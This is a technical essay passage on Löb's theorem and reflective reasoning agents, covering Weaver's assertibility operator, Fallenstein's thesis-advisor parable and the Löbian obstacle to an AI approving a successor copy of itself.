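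M's designers could justify the release rule by reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus the axiom that T is Σ1-sound. This theory proves □□φ → □φ, where □ still means provability in T. If they then installed the rule, M would work as they intended, but it couldn't repeat their argument about the way it now reasons.

### Smullyan's stable reasoners

In 1986, the logician Raymond Smullyan restated results of this kind as facts about people who reason about their own beliefs. His reasoners know propositional logic and draw the obvious conclusions from what they believe. If they believe p, they also believe Bp, where Bp means "the reasoner believes p". They also believe that all of this is true of them, so D1, D2 and D3 hold with B in place of □. If they can also form self-referential beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to them. Such reasoners believe Bp → p only when they already believe p, a property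 Smullyan called modesty.

A reasoner is stable if they believe p whenever they believe Bp, and unstable if they believe that they believe something they don't. Stability is the same condition as the release rule. Any reasoner without false beliefs is stable, because if their belief in Bp is true, they believe p.

A reasoner is stable if it believes p whenever it believes that it believes p. A consistent reasoner cannot be stable if it believes that it is stable, harmless as that belief seems. To believe that it is stable, the reasoner must believe BBp → Bp for every p, where Bp means that the reasoner believes p. By Löb's theorem, applied to Bp, it then believes Bp for every p. If it were stable, it would therefore believe every p and be inconsistent. A consistent reasoner with this belief must therefore be unstable, and for every sentence it doesn't believe, it falsely believes that it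 does.

This is a problem for reflective consistency as applied to belief. M can follow its standard indefinitely, but T can prove that the standard is reliable only if something is wrong with T.

### Weaker laws of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists usually describe rational agents with logics of knowledge and belief, whose laws go beyond those of provability. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. In KD45, the most common logic of belief, an agent never believes both φ and ¬φ. In both logics, the agent knows or believes every theorem of the logic, including these laws about itself.

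*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024), an unrefereed draft, argues that S5, a standard logic of knowledge, and KD45, a standard logic of belief, can't describe agents that understand self-referential sentences. Both logics have analogues of the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3, so Löb's theorem follows once the language contains the self-referential sentence ψ used in its proof. In S5, the agent knows Kφ → φ for every φ, where Kφ means "the agent knows φ", and by Löb's theorem it therefore knows every φ. In KD45, the agent believes that it doesn't believe 0 = 1. By the reasoning behind Gödel's second theorem, it then believes 0 = 1, which KD45 rules out.

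One way out is to exclude self-referential sentences from the language, but Ahrenbach thinks that people plainly understand them and that an advanced artificial agent would too. He also considers giving up the law that knowledge is true, and sets the idea aside because it goes against the whole history of Western philosophy. Instead he gives up D3, which in these logics is positive introspection: an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. He calls his main logic LSED^R, where R stands for "reasonable". Its axioms and rules are:

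- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and the same for B.
- Kφ → φ. What the agent knows is true.
- Bφ → ¬B¬φ. The agent's beliefs are consistent.
- Kφ → Bφ. The agent believes what it knows.
- Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, or Reasonable Belief. The agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- From φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.
- From φ, infer Kφ, provided that φ is a theorem.

His other logic, LSED^S, replaces Reasonable Belief with Supported Belief, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ. This is a weaker requirement, since an agent could believe φ and also believe that it doesn't know φ, as long as the second belief is not knowledge.

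Unlike S5 and KD45, both logics lack positive introspection for knowledge and for belief. They also omit negative introspection, the principle that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't, because in S5 that principle implies positive introspection. Both leave out the stronger condition Bφ → BKφ, under which an agent that believes something also believes that it knows it. Together with Kφ → Bφ, that condition would imply positive introspection for belief.

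Giving up positive introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem at line 6, but it doesn't make Ahrenbach's logics consistent, because a shorter argument reaches a contradiction without it. In the talk slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) gives a short proof that the reflection schema and D1 are inconsistent together, a result Whittle also reached. The same steps work for K. Let γ be equivalent to ¬Kγ, so that γ amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence".

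1. Kγ → γ, because knowledge is true.
2. Kγ → ¬γ, because γ is equivalent to ¬Kγ.
3. ¬Kγ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. γ, from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. Kγ, because γ is now a theorem and the agent knows every theorem. This contradicts line 3.

Both of Ahrenbach's logics contain everything this argument uses. His first example of a self-referential sentence is "agent i does not believe this proposition", and he adds that K would work as well as B. Because he requires the language to contain such sentences, both logics are inconsistent for the agents he designed them for.

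His definition of a safe logic misses the problem because it depends only on whether Löb's theorem is derivable. To show that Löb's theorem fails for belief, he describes a model of possible worlds in which an agent believes whatever holds at all the worlds it can see. One world sees only itself, and p is false there. At that world, the agent believes exactly what is true, so a sentence ψ equivalent to "if the agent believes ψ, then p" would be equivalent to its own negation. The model therefore cannot contain ψ, which the proof of Löb's theorem requires.

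The belief axioms, without K, are compatible with self-reference. In 1987 Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published a consistent theory of truth that satisfies all of them if we read B as "it is true that". But M can't make use of this, because D3 is a theorem about provability in T and M's designers can't remove it. Ahrenbach more or less concedes the point when he describes the agents of provability logic as embedded in the world of mathematics, and offers his own logics for agents that deal with the external world.

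A different repair keeps the law that whatever is known is true but doesn't let the agent know every instance of it. Solovay did this for provability in 1976 by adding □φ → φ to GL as an axiom for every φ and dropping the rule that lets one put a box in front of any theorem. The resulting logic proves exactly those formulas that are true of provability in Peano arithmetic, whether or not Peano arithmetic can prove them. On this account, everything the reasoner can prove is true, but the reasoner can't prove that this is so.

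### Relying on a logic without asserting that it is sound

The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* accepts that an agent can't prove its logic sound, but denies that this matters. It argues that soundness depends on how formulas correspond to the agent's environment, which manipulating formulas can't establish. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling will reach wrong conclusions about some positions, however simple its logic is. The post compares this to Hume's problem of induction, since no one can justify their way of reasoning from first principles, yet people go on reasoning. Every agent must therefore believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound. An agent with this belief will accept the conclusion of any proof in its logic, no matter who found the proof, and can leave finding proofs to others.

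A commenter replied that this merely creates a new system. Let L be the agent's logic, and let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L′ can trust agents that reason in L, but not agents that reason in L′, including itself. The commenter also pointed out that adding "L is sound" to L as an axiom is harmless if L really is sound, although the post had claimed that this would make the logic inconsistent. Löb's theorem causes trouble only for a system that affirms its own soundness, including that of the new axiom.

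Later in the exchange, the commenter distinguished the principles an agent relies on, which guide its actions, from the principles it asserts, which it would endorse if asked. An agent built on L relies on L but can't assert that L is reliable. To trust another agent's future reasoning, it would have to assert the principles the other relies on. So it can't trust an agent just like itself, which is the obstacle the post set out to remove.

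The post's author accepted Löb's theorem but rejected this standard of trust. If agent B acts only on valid proofs in L, agent A only needs to rely on L being sound. B's other beliefs don't matter and could even be inconsistent. The commenter kept asking what an agent would do differently if it held such a belief, but didn't get a clear answer.

The commenter is right about agents like M. Relying on T's soundness without asserting it wouldn't help M use a finished proof from another program, because the checked-proof principle already lets M do that. To decide now about proofs that nobody has found yet, M needs to prove some general statement, and a belief held outside the logic doesn't provide that proof.

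M's designers could change the rule by which it acts, and allow it to switch on any program that acts only on proofs in T. This may be sensible, but M would then no longer act only on proofs in T, so the rule would not allow it to switch on a program that worked the same way as M. Relying without asserting accurately describes how an agent can use the release rule, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to approve other agents that rely on the same thing.

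### Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness

People who reason in Peano arithmetic generally believe that its theorems are true, even though Peano arithmetic can't prove this. Some philosophers defend the implicit commitment thesis, which says that accepting a mathematical theory commits a person to statements the theory doesn't prove, such as its consistency or its reflection schema. If the thesis is correct, an agent that accepts T ought to accept the reflection schema for T as well, even without a proof in T.

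*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) argues for a version of the thesis in which anyone who is mathematically certain of a theory's axioms, under a description that they understand, is in a position to be certain of every instance of its reflection schema. A person is mathematically certain of a statement if they have no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical doubts about whether numbers exist don't count. Brauer's example of a theory that deserves such certainty is Robinson arithmetic, a few basic axioms about 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order.

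There are no mathematical grounds for doubting that if φ is provable, then φ. Such grounds would require a mathematically plausible scenario in which φ is provable from the axioms but false. Whatever follows from the axioms is true wherever the axioms are, so at least one axiom would have to be false in that scenario. Because the axioms are certain, this can't happen in any plausible scenario.

If T is certain, so is the theory that adds T's reflection schema to T. The same step applies to this new theory, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939. Brauer concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that some list of axioms and axiom schemas yields all and only the mathematically certain statements. If someone were, the list's consistency would also be certain, but by Gödel's second theorem the list doesn't yield it.

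Brauer doesn't think his argument covers theories that are less than certain. Since everything follows from an inconsistent theory, anyone who uses a theory has a practical reason to presuppose that it is consistent, but this isn't evidence that it is. Even the practical reason is weaker than it looks, because an inconsistent theory may do no harm if the shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to find. And if his argument applied to ordinary justified belief, it would follow that nobody has ever justifiably believed an inconsistent theory. That is hard to accept, because Gottlob Frege surely had good reasons for his axioms before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

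Walter Dean objects to the thesis that accepting a theory commits a person to something beyond it. He argues that some people have a coherent reason to accept a theory and nothing more, such as finitists, who accept only a restricted part of arithmetic because they distrust reasoning about infinite totalities. Brauer replies that his version of the thesis doesn't apply to finitists, because they can't recognise the description of their whole theory as something they accept. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* takes a middle position, on which accepting a theory commits a person only to a fixed set of principles that express a minimal requirement of soundness. It argues that finitists and others like them can accept these principles without giving up their view.

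Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". According to him, people who accept a theory quickly add a structure that the theory describes, or some principles about truth. They use these to prove informally that the theory is sound, forget what they added, and conclude that they were committed to soundness all along. He points out that real soundness proofs take work, and that logicians have made bad mistakes even in setting up systems of logic.

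Applying Löb's theorem to Brauer's argument gives this diagnosis some support. Take a theory T with finitely many axioms, and let A be the conjunction of its axioms. Brauer treats it as obvious that if A holds and φ is provable from A, then φ. But T proves A, so if it could also prove this step, it would prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T therefore cannot prove the step for any φ that it does not prove. Anyone who finds the step obvious is drawing on an understanding of proof and truth that goes beyond T. Brauer answers a related objection by saying that a person can have these reasons without being able to spell them out. This is plausible for people, but M acts only on what it has proved.

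Halbach also raises what he calls the overthinking objection. If the thesis were true, a person could accept a reasonable theory and end up committed to every sentence. PA⁺ shows how this could happen, since it is consistent but becomes inconsistent if we add the statement that it is consistent. Defenders could restrict the thesis to sound theories, but Halbach thinks that people must be able to tell whether a restriction applies to the theory they are considering, and they can't tell whether it is sound. Still, he doesn't base the objection on PA⁺, because nobody has a good reason to accept it.

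His better example starts from Peano arithmetic and adds a truth predicate that obeys the usual rules, such as that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. The rules also cover sentences that mention truth. This theory proves nothing new about numbers, and it can prove that logic is sound. A second theory adds the statement that all theorems of the first are true, a third adds the same statement about the second, and so on. After any finite number of steps, the theory's arithmetical theorems are still true. But the union of all these theories has the same defect as PA⁺. It proves of each particular number that the number has a certain property, and also proves that some number lacks it. Adding the statement that all the union's theorems are true produces a contradiction.

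Halbach admits that a defender of the thesis could call the starting theory unreasonable, although it is then unclear what makes a theory reasonable. He wants more examples and a sharper statement of the thesis before settling the matter. The question may well stay open for people, but his view seems the better guide for a machine whose axioms are all written down. If M's designers want it to accept the reflection schema for T, they have to add the schema as a new assumption and argue for it as they would for any other axiom.

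## When knowing that a proof exists should permit action

Under the strict policy, M may act only when it has a proof of the licence A. Weaver tests it on four cases in which M has excellent grounds for accepting A but is still not allowed to act.

### Four cases

Suppose M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T and alerts M when it finds a proof of A. M has proved that the assistant works correctly, so when the alert comes, M can conclude □A but not A. To conclude A, M has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that every line will pass. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver compares M to someone who wants to build a spaceship and has a program fill in the tedious details of a safety proof. When the program reports success, the builder knows that a safety proof exists but doesn't yet know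 that the ship won't blow up.

In the second case, M knows that a proof exists but could never finish writing it out. The strict policy then prevents M from ever acting, rather than just delaying it.

In the third case, the licence is a general statement, "for every n, A(n)", where A(n) might be the statement that the program doesn't open both valves at step n. M may be able to prove each instance but not the general statement. Weaver sees nothing wrong with that, because the instances may have no common reason for being true. For any particular n, a computation can settle whether the first n digits of π contain a run of a hundred 9s, but it doesn't explain the answer for other values of n. The case becomes strange when M has also proved "for every n, □A(n)", because M then knows that every instance has a proof and still can't act.

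Finally, M might prove "A or □A" without finding out which half holds. Weaver got this case from Cameron Freer and illustrates it with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Suppose that the spaceship is safe if the hypothesis is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The ship seems safe to build either way, but the builder has proved neither A nor □A.

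### Accepting □A as a licence

The designers could program M so that whenever it accepts a sentence as a licence, it also accepts as a licence the statement that the sentence is provable. M would then act on a proof of any of A, □A, □□A and so on. Given a proof of □A, M would do what a proof of A would have allowed, but it would never conclude A from □A, so this doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem.

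The new rule handles the assistant and the proof that is too long to write, but not the third case, where M has "for every n, □A(n)" and would need □(for every n, A(n)). T can't in general move "for every n" inside the box, and its own consistency is again the counterexample. A Σ1-sound T proves neither its own consistency nor any version of that statement with boxes in front. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether T could be designed to prove "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, □A(n)". The same example shows that no consistent T can do this.

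The rule doesn't help with "A or □A" either. Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent in T to ¬□G, is a simple example. "G or □G" amounts to "¬□G or □G", which is true by its form alone, so T proves it. But a Σ1-sound T doesn't prove G, □G, □□G or any longer version. (The problem doesn't arise if A is a Σ1 statement, such as "the program eventually shuts the valve". T then proves A → □A, so it can get □A from "A or □A".)

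M's designers can often see that acting would be safe in these two cases. Suppose that T is Σ1-sound and that a machine can check each A(n). If T proves "for every n, □A(n)", then it proves □A(n) for each particular n, so each A(n) has a proof and is true. Now let A be the statement that the program never opens both valves, and suppose that T proves "A or □A". If A were false, a trace of the program up to the step where both valves are open would give a proof of "not A" in T, so T would also prove □A. Since T is Σ1-sound, it would then prove A as well and be inconsistent, which is impossible for a Σ1-sound theory, so A is true.

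The designers could therefore add both forms to the list of licences. But M might next prove "for every n, A(n) or □A(n)", or some longer combination. The list would never be finished, so the designers need a general rule.

### Deleting the boxes

Under one simple rule, M would ignore provability and accept any sentence that turns into A when the boxes are removed. This rule covers both difficult cases, because "A or □A" becomes "A or A" and "for every n, □A(n)" becomes "for every n, A(n)".

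Weaver rejects this rule because removing boxes can turn a theorem into a falsehood. Let □ mean provability in Peano arithmetic for a moment, and let Con be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, which Peano arithmetic can prove about itself,

□Con → □(0 = 1).

If Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. In symbols, this is □Con → □(0 = 1), where □ means "Peano arithmetic proves". Without the boxes, it becomes Con → 0 = 1, which means that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent that drops the boxes would therefore do whatever it was supposed to do if arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. Con stands for ¬□(0 = 1), and dropping that box too is worse, because it gives "if 0 ≠ 1, then 0 = 1".

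Adding a truth predicate to T seems more promising, because M could then reason that either A is true, or A is provable and therefore true. But if the predicate applies to every sentence of the new theory, including sentences about truth, it leads to the liar paradox. If it applies only to sentences of T, M can trust proofs in T, but M now reasons in the new theory, and the proof it expects to find may use the truth predicate.

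### Assertibility

Weaver's remedy is a second operator, Ass. Ass(A) means that A is assertible, or in other words that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics, such a justification is a proof, but not necessarily a formal proof in T. Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, takes a proof to be a piece of text that compels anyone who understands it to accept the conclusion. He doesn't define this notion in simpler terms. Instead he gives axioms for it:

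- Ass(A or B) ↔ Ass(A) or Ass(B).
- Ass(A and B) ↔ Ass(A) and Ass(B).
- If Ass(A(n)) for some n, then Ass(for some n, A(n)).
- Ass(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, Ass(A(n)).
- Ass(A → B) → (Ass(A) → Ass(B)).
- A → Ass(A). Weaver calls this capture.

The first axiom would be false of provability in T, because T proves "G or ¬G" but a Σ1-sound T proves neither G nor ¬G. Weaver uses the constructive meaning of "or", under which a proof of "A or B" must be a proof of A or a proof of B.

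The fourth axiom lets the agent move "for every n" inside the operator, which it can't do with □. Weaver justifies this by allowing infinitely long proofs. If each A(n) has a proof, these proofs together make up a single proof of the general statement. No machine could write down or check such a proof, so Ass(A) can hold when neither M nor anything else could finish a proof of A.

Capture also fails for □. On Weaver's constructive reading, proving A → Ass(A) means turning any proof of A into a proof of Ass(A). This is possible because a proof must be recognizable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can also see that A is assertible. Read this way, capture doesn't mean that people can discover every truth.

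Weaver refuses the converse, Ass(A) → A, even though it seems obvious that a perfectly justified statement must be true. As a general law, the converse would guarantee every proof, including proofs that rely on the law itself. He compares it to an axiom that asserts the consistency of a theory containing that axiom. In *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), he refuses it even when A is 0 = 1. A compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous, he writes, but nothing outside mathematics guarantees that our axioms will stay consistent as we keep adding to them.

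Statements about Ass also follow intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Two proofs might each depend on the other for their validity, and then there may be no fact about whether either is valid. Weaver's *Truth and the liar paradox* (2011) adds that we must be able to recognize a proof as a proof, but need not always be able to recognize a failed proof as a failure. Ordinary statements of arithmetic still follow classical logic, because Weaver adds "A or ¬A" as an axiom for each of them.

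A liar sentence shows why both restrictions matter. Let L be equivalent to ¬Ass(L). If L holds, then so does ¬Ass(L), but capture gives Ass(L), which is a contradiction, so ¬L. If we also had the law Ass(L) → L, then ¬L would give ¬Ass(L), which is equivalent to L, and we would have proved both L and ¬L.

If instead we assumed "Ass(L) or ¬Ass(L)", we could prove Ass(0 = 1). In the first case, L is assertible, and so is ¬L because we have proved it, which makes 0 = 1 assertible. In the second case, we get L, which contradicts ¬L, so everything follows, including Ass(0 = 1). Without either assumption, the argument stops before reaching a harmful conclusion.

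### T proves that its theorems are assertible

Weaver starts from a base theory S, which contains Peano arithmetic and has no sentences about Ass. To get the theory that M will use, he adds the operator Ass, its axioms, and induction for sentences that contain Ass. From here on, T is this enlarged theory, and □φ means that φ has a proof in it.

He adds one more axiom to T, the jump axiom, which states that all the axioms listed so far are assertible. Capture already gives Ass(B) for each axiom B separately, but there are infinitely many axioms, and M needs a single statement that covers them all.

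Theorem 3.1 of Weaver's paper is that T proves, as a single statement,

for every sentence φ, □φ → Ass(φ).

Take any proof in T. The argument goes through its lines in order and shows that each of them is assertible.

1. If the line is an ordinary axiom, it is assertible by the jump axiom.
2. If the line is the jump axiom itself, it is assertible by capture, because T has that axiom.
3. If the line follows by modus ponens from A and A → B, then both of those earlier lines are assertible, so Ass(B) follows by the fifth axiom.
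4. Weaver's version of modus ponens also goes from "for every n, A(n)" and "for every n, A(n) → B(n)" to "for every n, B(n)". Here the fourth axiom moves "for every n" outside Ass, the fifth axiom deals with each n, and the fourth moves it back inside.

By induction on the length of the proof, its last line is assertible. T can carry out this argument because it has induction for sentences that contain Ass.

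It follows that T proves that its own consistency is assertible. For every n, it is provable that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements is assertible by the theorem, and the general statement, that T is consistent, is then assertible by the fourth axiom. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because T can't infer that it is consistent from the fact that its consistency is assertible.

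### The box rule

Weaver now replaces the old licensing rule with what he calls the box rule (he writes Ass as a box), under which Ass(A) licenses every action that A licenses. The four cases then go as follows.

- When the assistant reports a proof of A, M has □A, and Theorem 3.1 gives Ass(A).
- When M shows that an unmanageably long proof of A exists, it again has □A, and therefore Ass(A).
- When M proves "for every n, □A(n)", it gets "for every n, Ass(A(n))" from Theorem 3.1, and Ass(for every n, A(n)) from the fourth axiom.
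- When M proves "A or □A", it gets Ass(A) from the first half by capture and from the second half by Theorem 3.1.

The box rule also avoids the mistake of the rule that deleted boxes. M can't derive Ass(Con → 0 = 1) from □Con → □(0 = 1). Theorem 3.1 lets M go from □ to Ass but not from Ass to □, so M can't replace the □ in front of Con with Ass. Even if M had Ass(Con) → Ass(0 = 1), the fifth axiom wouldn't let it infer Ass(Con → 0 = 1).

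The rule is a clear improvement on a longer list of licences in that it has a single justification and covers "for every n, A(n) or □A(n)" without any addition.

### Whether the licences are true

The box rule permits more actions, which is useful only if those actions are safe. Weaver's Theorem 3.2 states that if the base theory S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T doesn't prove A, Ass(A), Ass(Ass(A)) or any sentence formed by applying Ass to A more times. So if S is sound, the box rule never lets M act on a false arithmetical licence.

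To prove the theorem, he builds a collection of rejected sentences in stages. At stage 0, he rejects every false sentence of arithmetic and no sentence of the form Ass(A). At each later stage, he rejects Ass(A) if he rejected A at the stage before. He rejects A → B if, at that stage or an earlier one, B was among the rejected sentences and A was not. None of T's axioms ever enters the collection, and if A and A → B both stay out, B does too. So no theorem of T is in it. But if A is a false sentence of arithmetic, A goes in at stage 0, Ass(A) at stage 1, Ass(Ass(A)) at stage 2, and so on.

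The construction also shows how excluded middle fails for Ass. The sentence ¬Ass(0 = 1) is short for Ass(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Weaver rejects it at stage 0, because by then he has rejected 0 = 1 but not Ass(0 = 1). He rejects Ass(0 = 1) at stage 1. T therefore proves neither Ass(0 = 1) nor its negation.

Soundness is a strong assumption, but assuming only consistency is not enough. In Weaver's example, S is the defective theory PA⁺. T then proves □(0 = 1) and, by Theorem 3.1, Ass(0 = 1). Since everything follows from 0 = 1, T proves Ass(A) for every A, and the box rule lets M take any action that has a licence. T is still consistent, because any model of PA⁺ becomes a model of T if we count every sentence as assertible.

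PA⁺ isn't Σ1-sound. Σ1-soundness is enough for a proof of □A, but it isn't enough for the box rule. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic proves some false Σ1 statement".

This axiom is false, but S is Σ1-sound. Suppose that S proved a false Σ1 statement σ. Then Peano arithmetic plus the true axiom ¬σ would prove that Peano arithmetic is Σ1-sound. Since ¬σ is one of its axioms, this theory would also prove that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove σ, and hence that Peano arithmetic plus ¬σ is consistent. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem because its axioms are true.

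Now suppose the designers enlarge S to T in Weaver's way, so that T proves that some Σ1 statement τ is false but has a proof. T then proves that τ is assertible, by Theorem 3.1, and that ¬τ is assertible, by capture. T therefore proves Ass(0 = 1), and M may again do anything. If the designers had let M act only on A, □A, □□A and so on, M would never have acted on a false claim that the program keeps the two valves from opening together. The box rule handles "A or □A" and similar statements all at once, but it requires the designers to assume more about the theory.

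Theorem 3.2 also covers only licences in the language of arithmetic. That language can express what a program does at each step, but describing a spaceship would require at least some physics as well. Weaver expects a similar theorem to hold for standard set theory if very large sets called inaccessible cardinals exist. The designers would again have to assume more than the theory itself can prove.

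### Acting on A without asserting it

M gets permission to act on A but doesn't derive A itself. It can still use a reported lemma in a longer argument and act on the result, as long as it keeps the conclusion inside Ass. If M has Ass(A) and can prove A → B, capture gives Ass(A → B), and the fifth axiom then gives Ass(B).

T doesn't let M conclude A whenever it has proved Ass(A), although such a rule would be simpler. Weaver's 2011 system had the rule, which he defended by arguing that a constructive proof of Ass(A) ought to provide a proof of A. He leaves it out of T because adding it would produce a stronger theory, whose theorems Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover. For example, M could apply the rule to its proof that the consistency of T is assertible, and conclude that T is consistent. If a proof uses the rule k times, Weaver's argument shows at most that its conclusion is assertible with k +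 1 copies of Ass in front. Weaver (2025), *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, allows the rule in some settings but not as a general principle, since relying on it everywhere would again assume that every proof of this kind is good.

T also proves something odd, since it can refute ¬Ass(0 = 1). The negation of the liar sentence L implies that L can't fail to be assertible. But ¬L is assertible, so if L is assertible, 0 = 1 is too. Assuming that 0 = 1 is not assertible therefore leads to a contradiction. In classical logic this would mean that 0 = 1 is assertible. In intuitionistic logic it means only that we can't rule this out, which is roughly how Weaver reads it. He admits that the related result about L is not a happy one.

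This matters for the box rule because, to justify the rule to itself, M would want to prove that Ass(A) implies A. When A is 0 = 1, T refutes that implication. An ordinary Σ1-sound theory can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so M's attitude to Ass is in one way worse than its attitude to □. Since 0 = 1 implies everything, a consistent T can't prove of any sentence that it is not assertible, just as it can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof.

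So the box rule, which M just follows, works only because the designers know something about T that M can't state. They know from Theorem 3.2 that T won't prove Ass(A) when A is false, which is not the same as knowing that everything assertible is true.

### The thesis advisor's theorem

In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein (2013) asks whether M is wrong to hesitate over a reported proof. The post came out of a workshop where participants discussed Weaver's proposal, and it covers the simple version, in which M acts on A, □A, □□A and so on.

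Fallenstein tells a story about a young mathematician who mentions a surprising theorem. Asked for the proof, she says that she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, and that she has carefully established that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and only states theorems after proving them. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his. The story takes place in a world with an infinite past, and the chain of advisors never ends. Each advisor's "proof" is that the previous advisor proved the theorem, so nobody has ever proved it directly.

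According to Fallenstein, a good solution has to rule out such chains. An agent may accept a theorem because someone else has proved it, but there should be only finitely many steps between that agent and someone with a real proof. This requires something to get smaller at each step back along the chain. It could be the strength of the theory, with each advisor using a weaker theory than her student, but then agents could trust only those who use weaker theories than their own.

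The number of boxes in Weaver's simple rule is a better candidate. Suppose a theorem prover displays A with the number 1584 to mean that it has proved A with 1584 boxes in front. A second prover that relies on this display can display A only with the number 1585 or higher. Anyone who follows the reports back will reach an actual proof of A after finitely many steps, and all the provers can use the same theory.

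This also explains an objection that both Fallenstein and Yudkowsky raised. Suppose the prover displays A whenever it has proved A with some number of boxes in front, but doesn't display the number. M can then conclude only that A is provable with n boxes for some unknown n. None of M's licences has this form, so M can't act on what the prover displays, even though the prover has the same standards as M. Fallenstein answers that M has reason to hesitate, because without the number M can't tell that the chain ends.

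The box rule doesn't obviously remove this difficulty. If the prover displays A whenever it has proved A with some number of copies of Ass in front, the steps that worked in the four cases give M only the statement "for some n, A with n copies of Ass". The designers could make this statement a licence too, but a prover that accepted the new licence would raise the same problem at the next level.

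The parable supports its moral but doesn't prove it, and Fallenstein admits to having no formal proof that every such chain must end. The parable has a formal counterpart, though. Let PA* be Peano arithmetic plus, for every φ, the axiom "if PA* proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem makes PA* inconsistent, and Fallenstein thinks one could prove this with a version of the story in which the advisors reason in PA*. Fallenstein expects Yudkowsky to object that the story needs an infinite world, and replies that standard mathematics can describe infinite worlds, so a principle that fails in one may lead to a formal contradiction.

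One reader suggested accepting the infinite chain, because someone in an infinite history would surely have noticed if the theorem were false. Another replied, I think correctly, that the advisors stand for fixed algorithms, which can't depart from their rules to re-examine the result.

The post didn't settle the matter. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 list of open problems, still includes this kind of trust, although researchers had by then made several new proposals for agents that build successors.

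### Less than certain

Several readers of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* thought the whole problem came from treating reports as certain. Real theorem provers make mistakes. One reader argued that even a tiny probability of error would ruin both the paradox and its solution. Another proposed that agents attach a probability to each theorem they import, so that trust weakens as the chain gets longer, and ask for the full proof once the probability is too low. Whoever checks the proof would then become a new authority on the theorem.

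This proposal has some of what Fallenstein wanted, because the chance that every report is correct now shrinks with each step. If each report independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct falls to a half after about 700 reports, and to zero in an infinite chain.

A third reader thought that an ideal reasoner should doubt its own conclusions as much as those of an equally good reasoner. A related comment describes a program that finds a proof of X, writes "a proof of X exists" to its hard drive, and shuts down. When the program restarts and reads the note, it can't be sure whether the note is its own reasoning or somebody else's. Someone could have written "2 + 2 = 5 is true" there instead, and even a detailed memory of finding a proof could be planted. The program would have to go through the proof again to be sure.

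These comments weaken the case for the strict policy. If M has to store intermediate results, it relies on a record of its earlier work, much as it relies on the assistant's reports. And if each line M checks carries some risk of error, checking a billion lines may be less reliable than checking a short proof of □A.

But they don't solve Weaver's problem. The readers doubt □A because they worry that the assistant is mistaken and there is no proof of A. Löb's theorem blocks the step from □A to A, even if M is certain that the assistant never makes mistakes. The reply in the discussion conceded that a real agent will certainly need probabilities, but added that nobody yet understood well how to assign them to mathematical statements, and that the difficulty might or might not remain once agents used them.

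## Why an agent cannot simply approve a copy of itself

In the cases so far, M performs the action itself, and another program at most supplies a proof. Suppose M instead wants to switch on a faster version of itself, give it control of the chemical plant and shut down. M must then approve whatever the new version will do, relying on proofs that nobody has found yet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. Yudkowsky explains in his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that "tiling" agents approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, which creates a repeating pattern. The simplest test of a design is whether an agent will approve an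 exact copy of itself.

### The Löbian obstacle

The agents in the model have a goal G, for instance that two particular valves in the plant are never open at once. The licence for an action b is the sentence b → G, "if the agent takes b, then G". An agent takes b only if it has proved b → G in T.

The parent, M1, and the child, M2, both follow this rule, with the same T and G. M1 is considering b₀, the action of switching M2 on, so it needs a proof of b₀ → G. It could try to prove this as follows.

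1. If M1 takes b₀, then M2 will take some action b. (M2 might have a default action for when it finds nothing better.)
2. M2 takes b only if □(b → G).
3. □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. M2 takes b, so G.

M1 can prove lines 1 and 2 by examining M2's program. Line 3 is an instance of the reflection schema, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T also proves b → G. M1 doesn't know which action M2 will choose, so it needs line 3 for every action open to M2, including the harmful ones.

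Suppose b opens both valves. A consistent T can't prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T, so M1 can't rule out that M2 will find a proof of b → G and act on it, even though no such proof exists if T is sound.

The handover works if M1 can predict M2's action b and prove b → G, but then M1 has already done the work it wanted M2 to do. LessWrong's wiki page *Tiling Agents* describes the trust M1 lacks as the ability to prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true. The failure to get this trust is called the Löbian obstacle.

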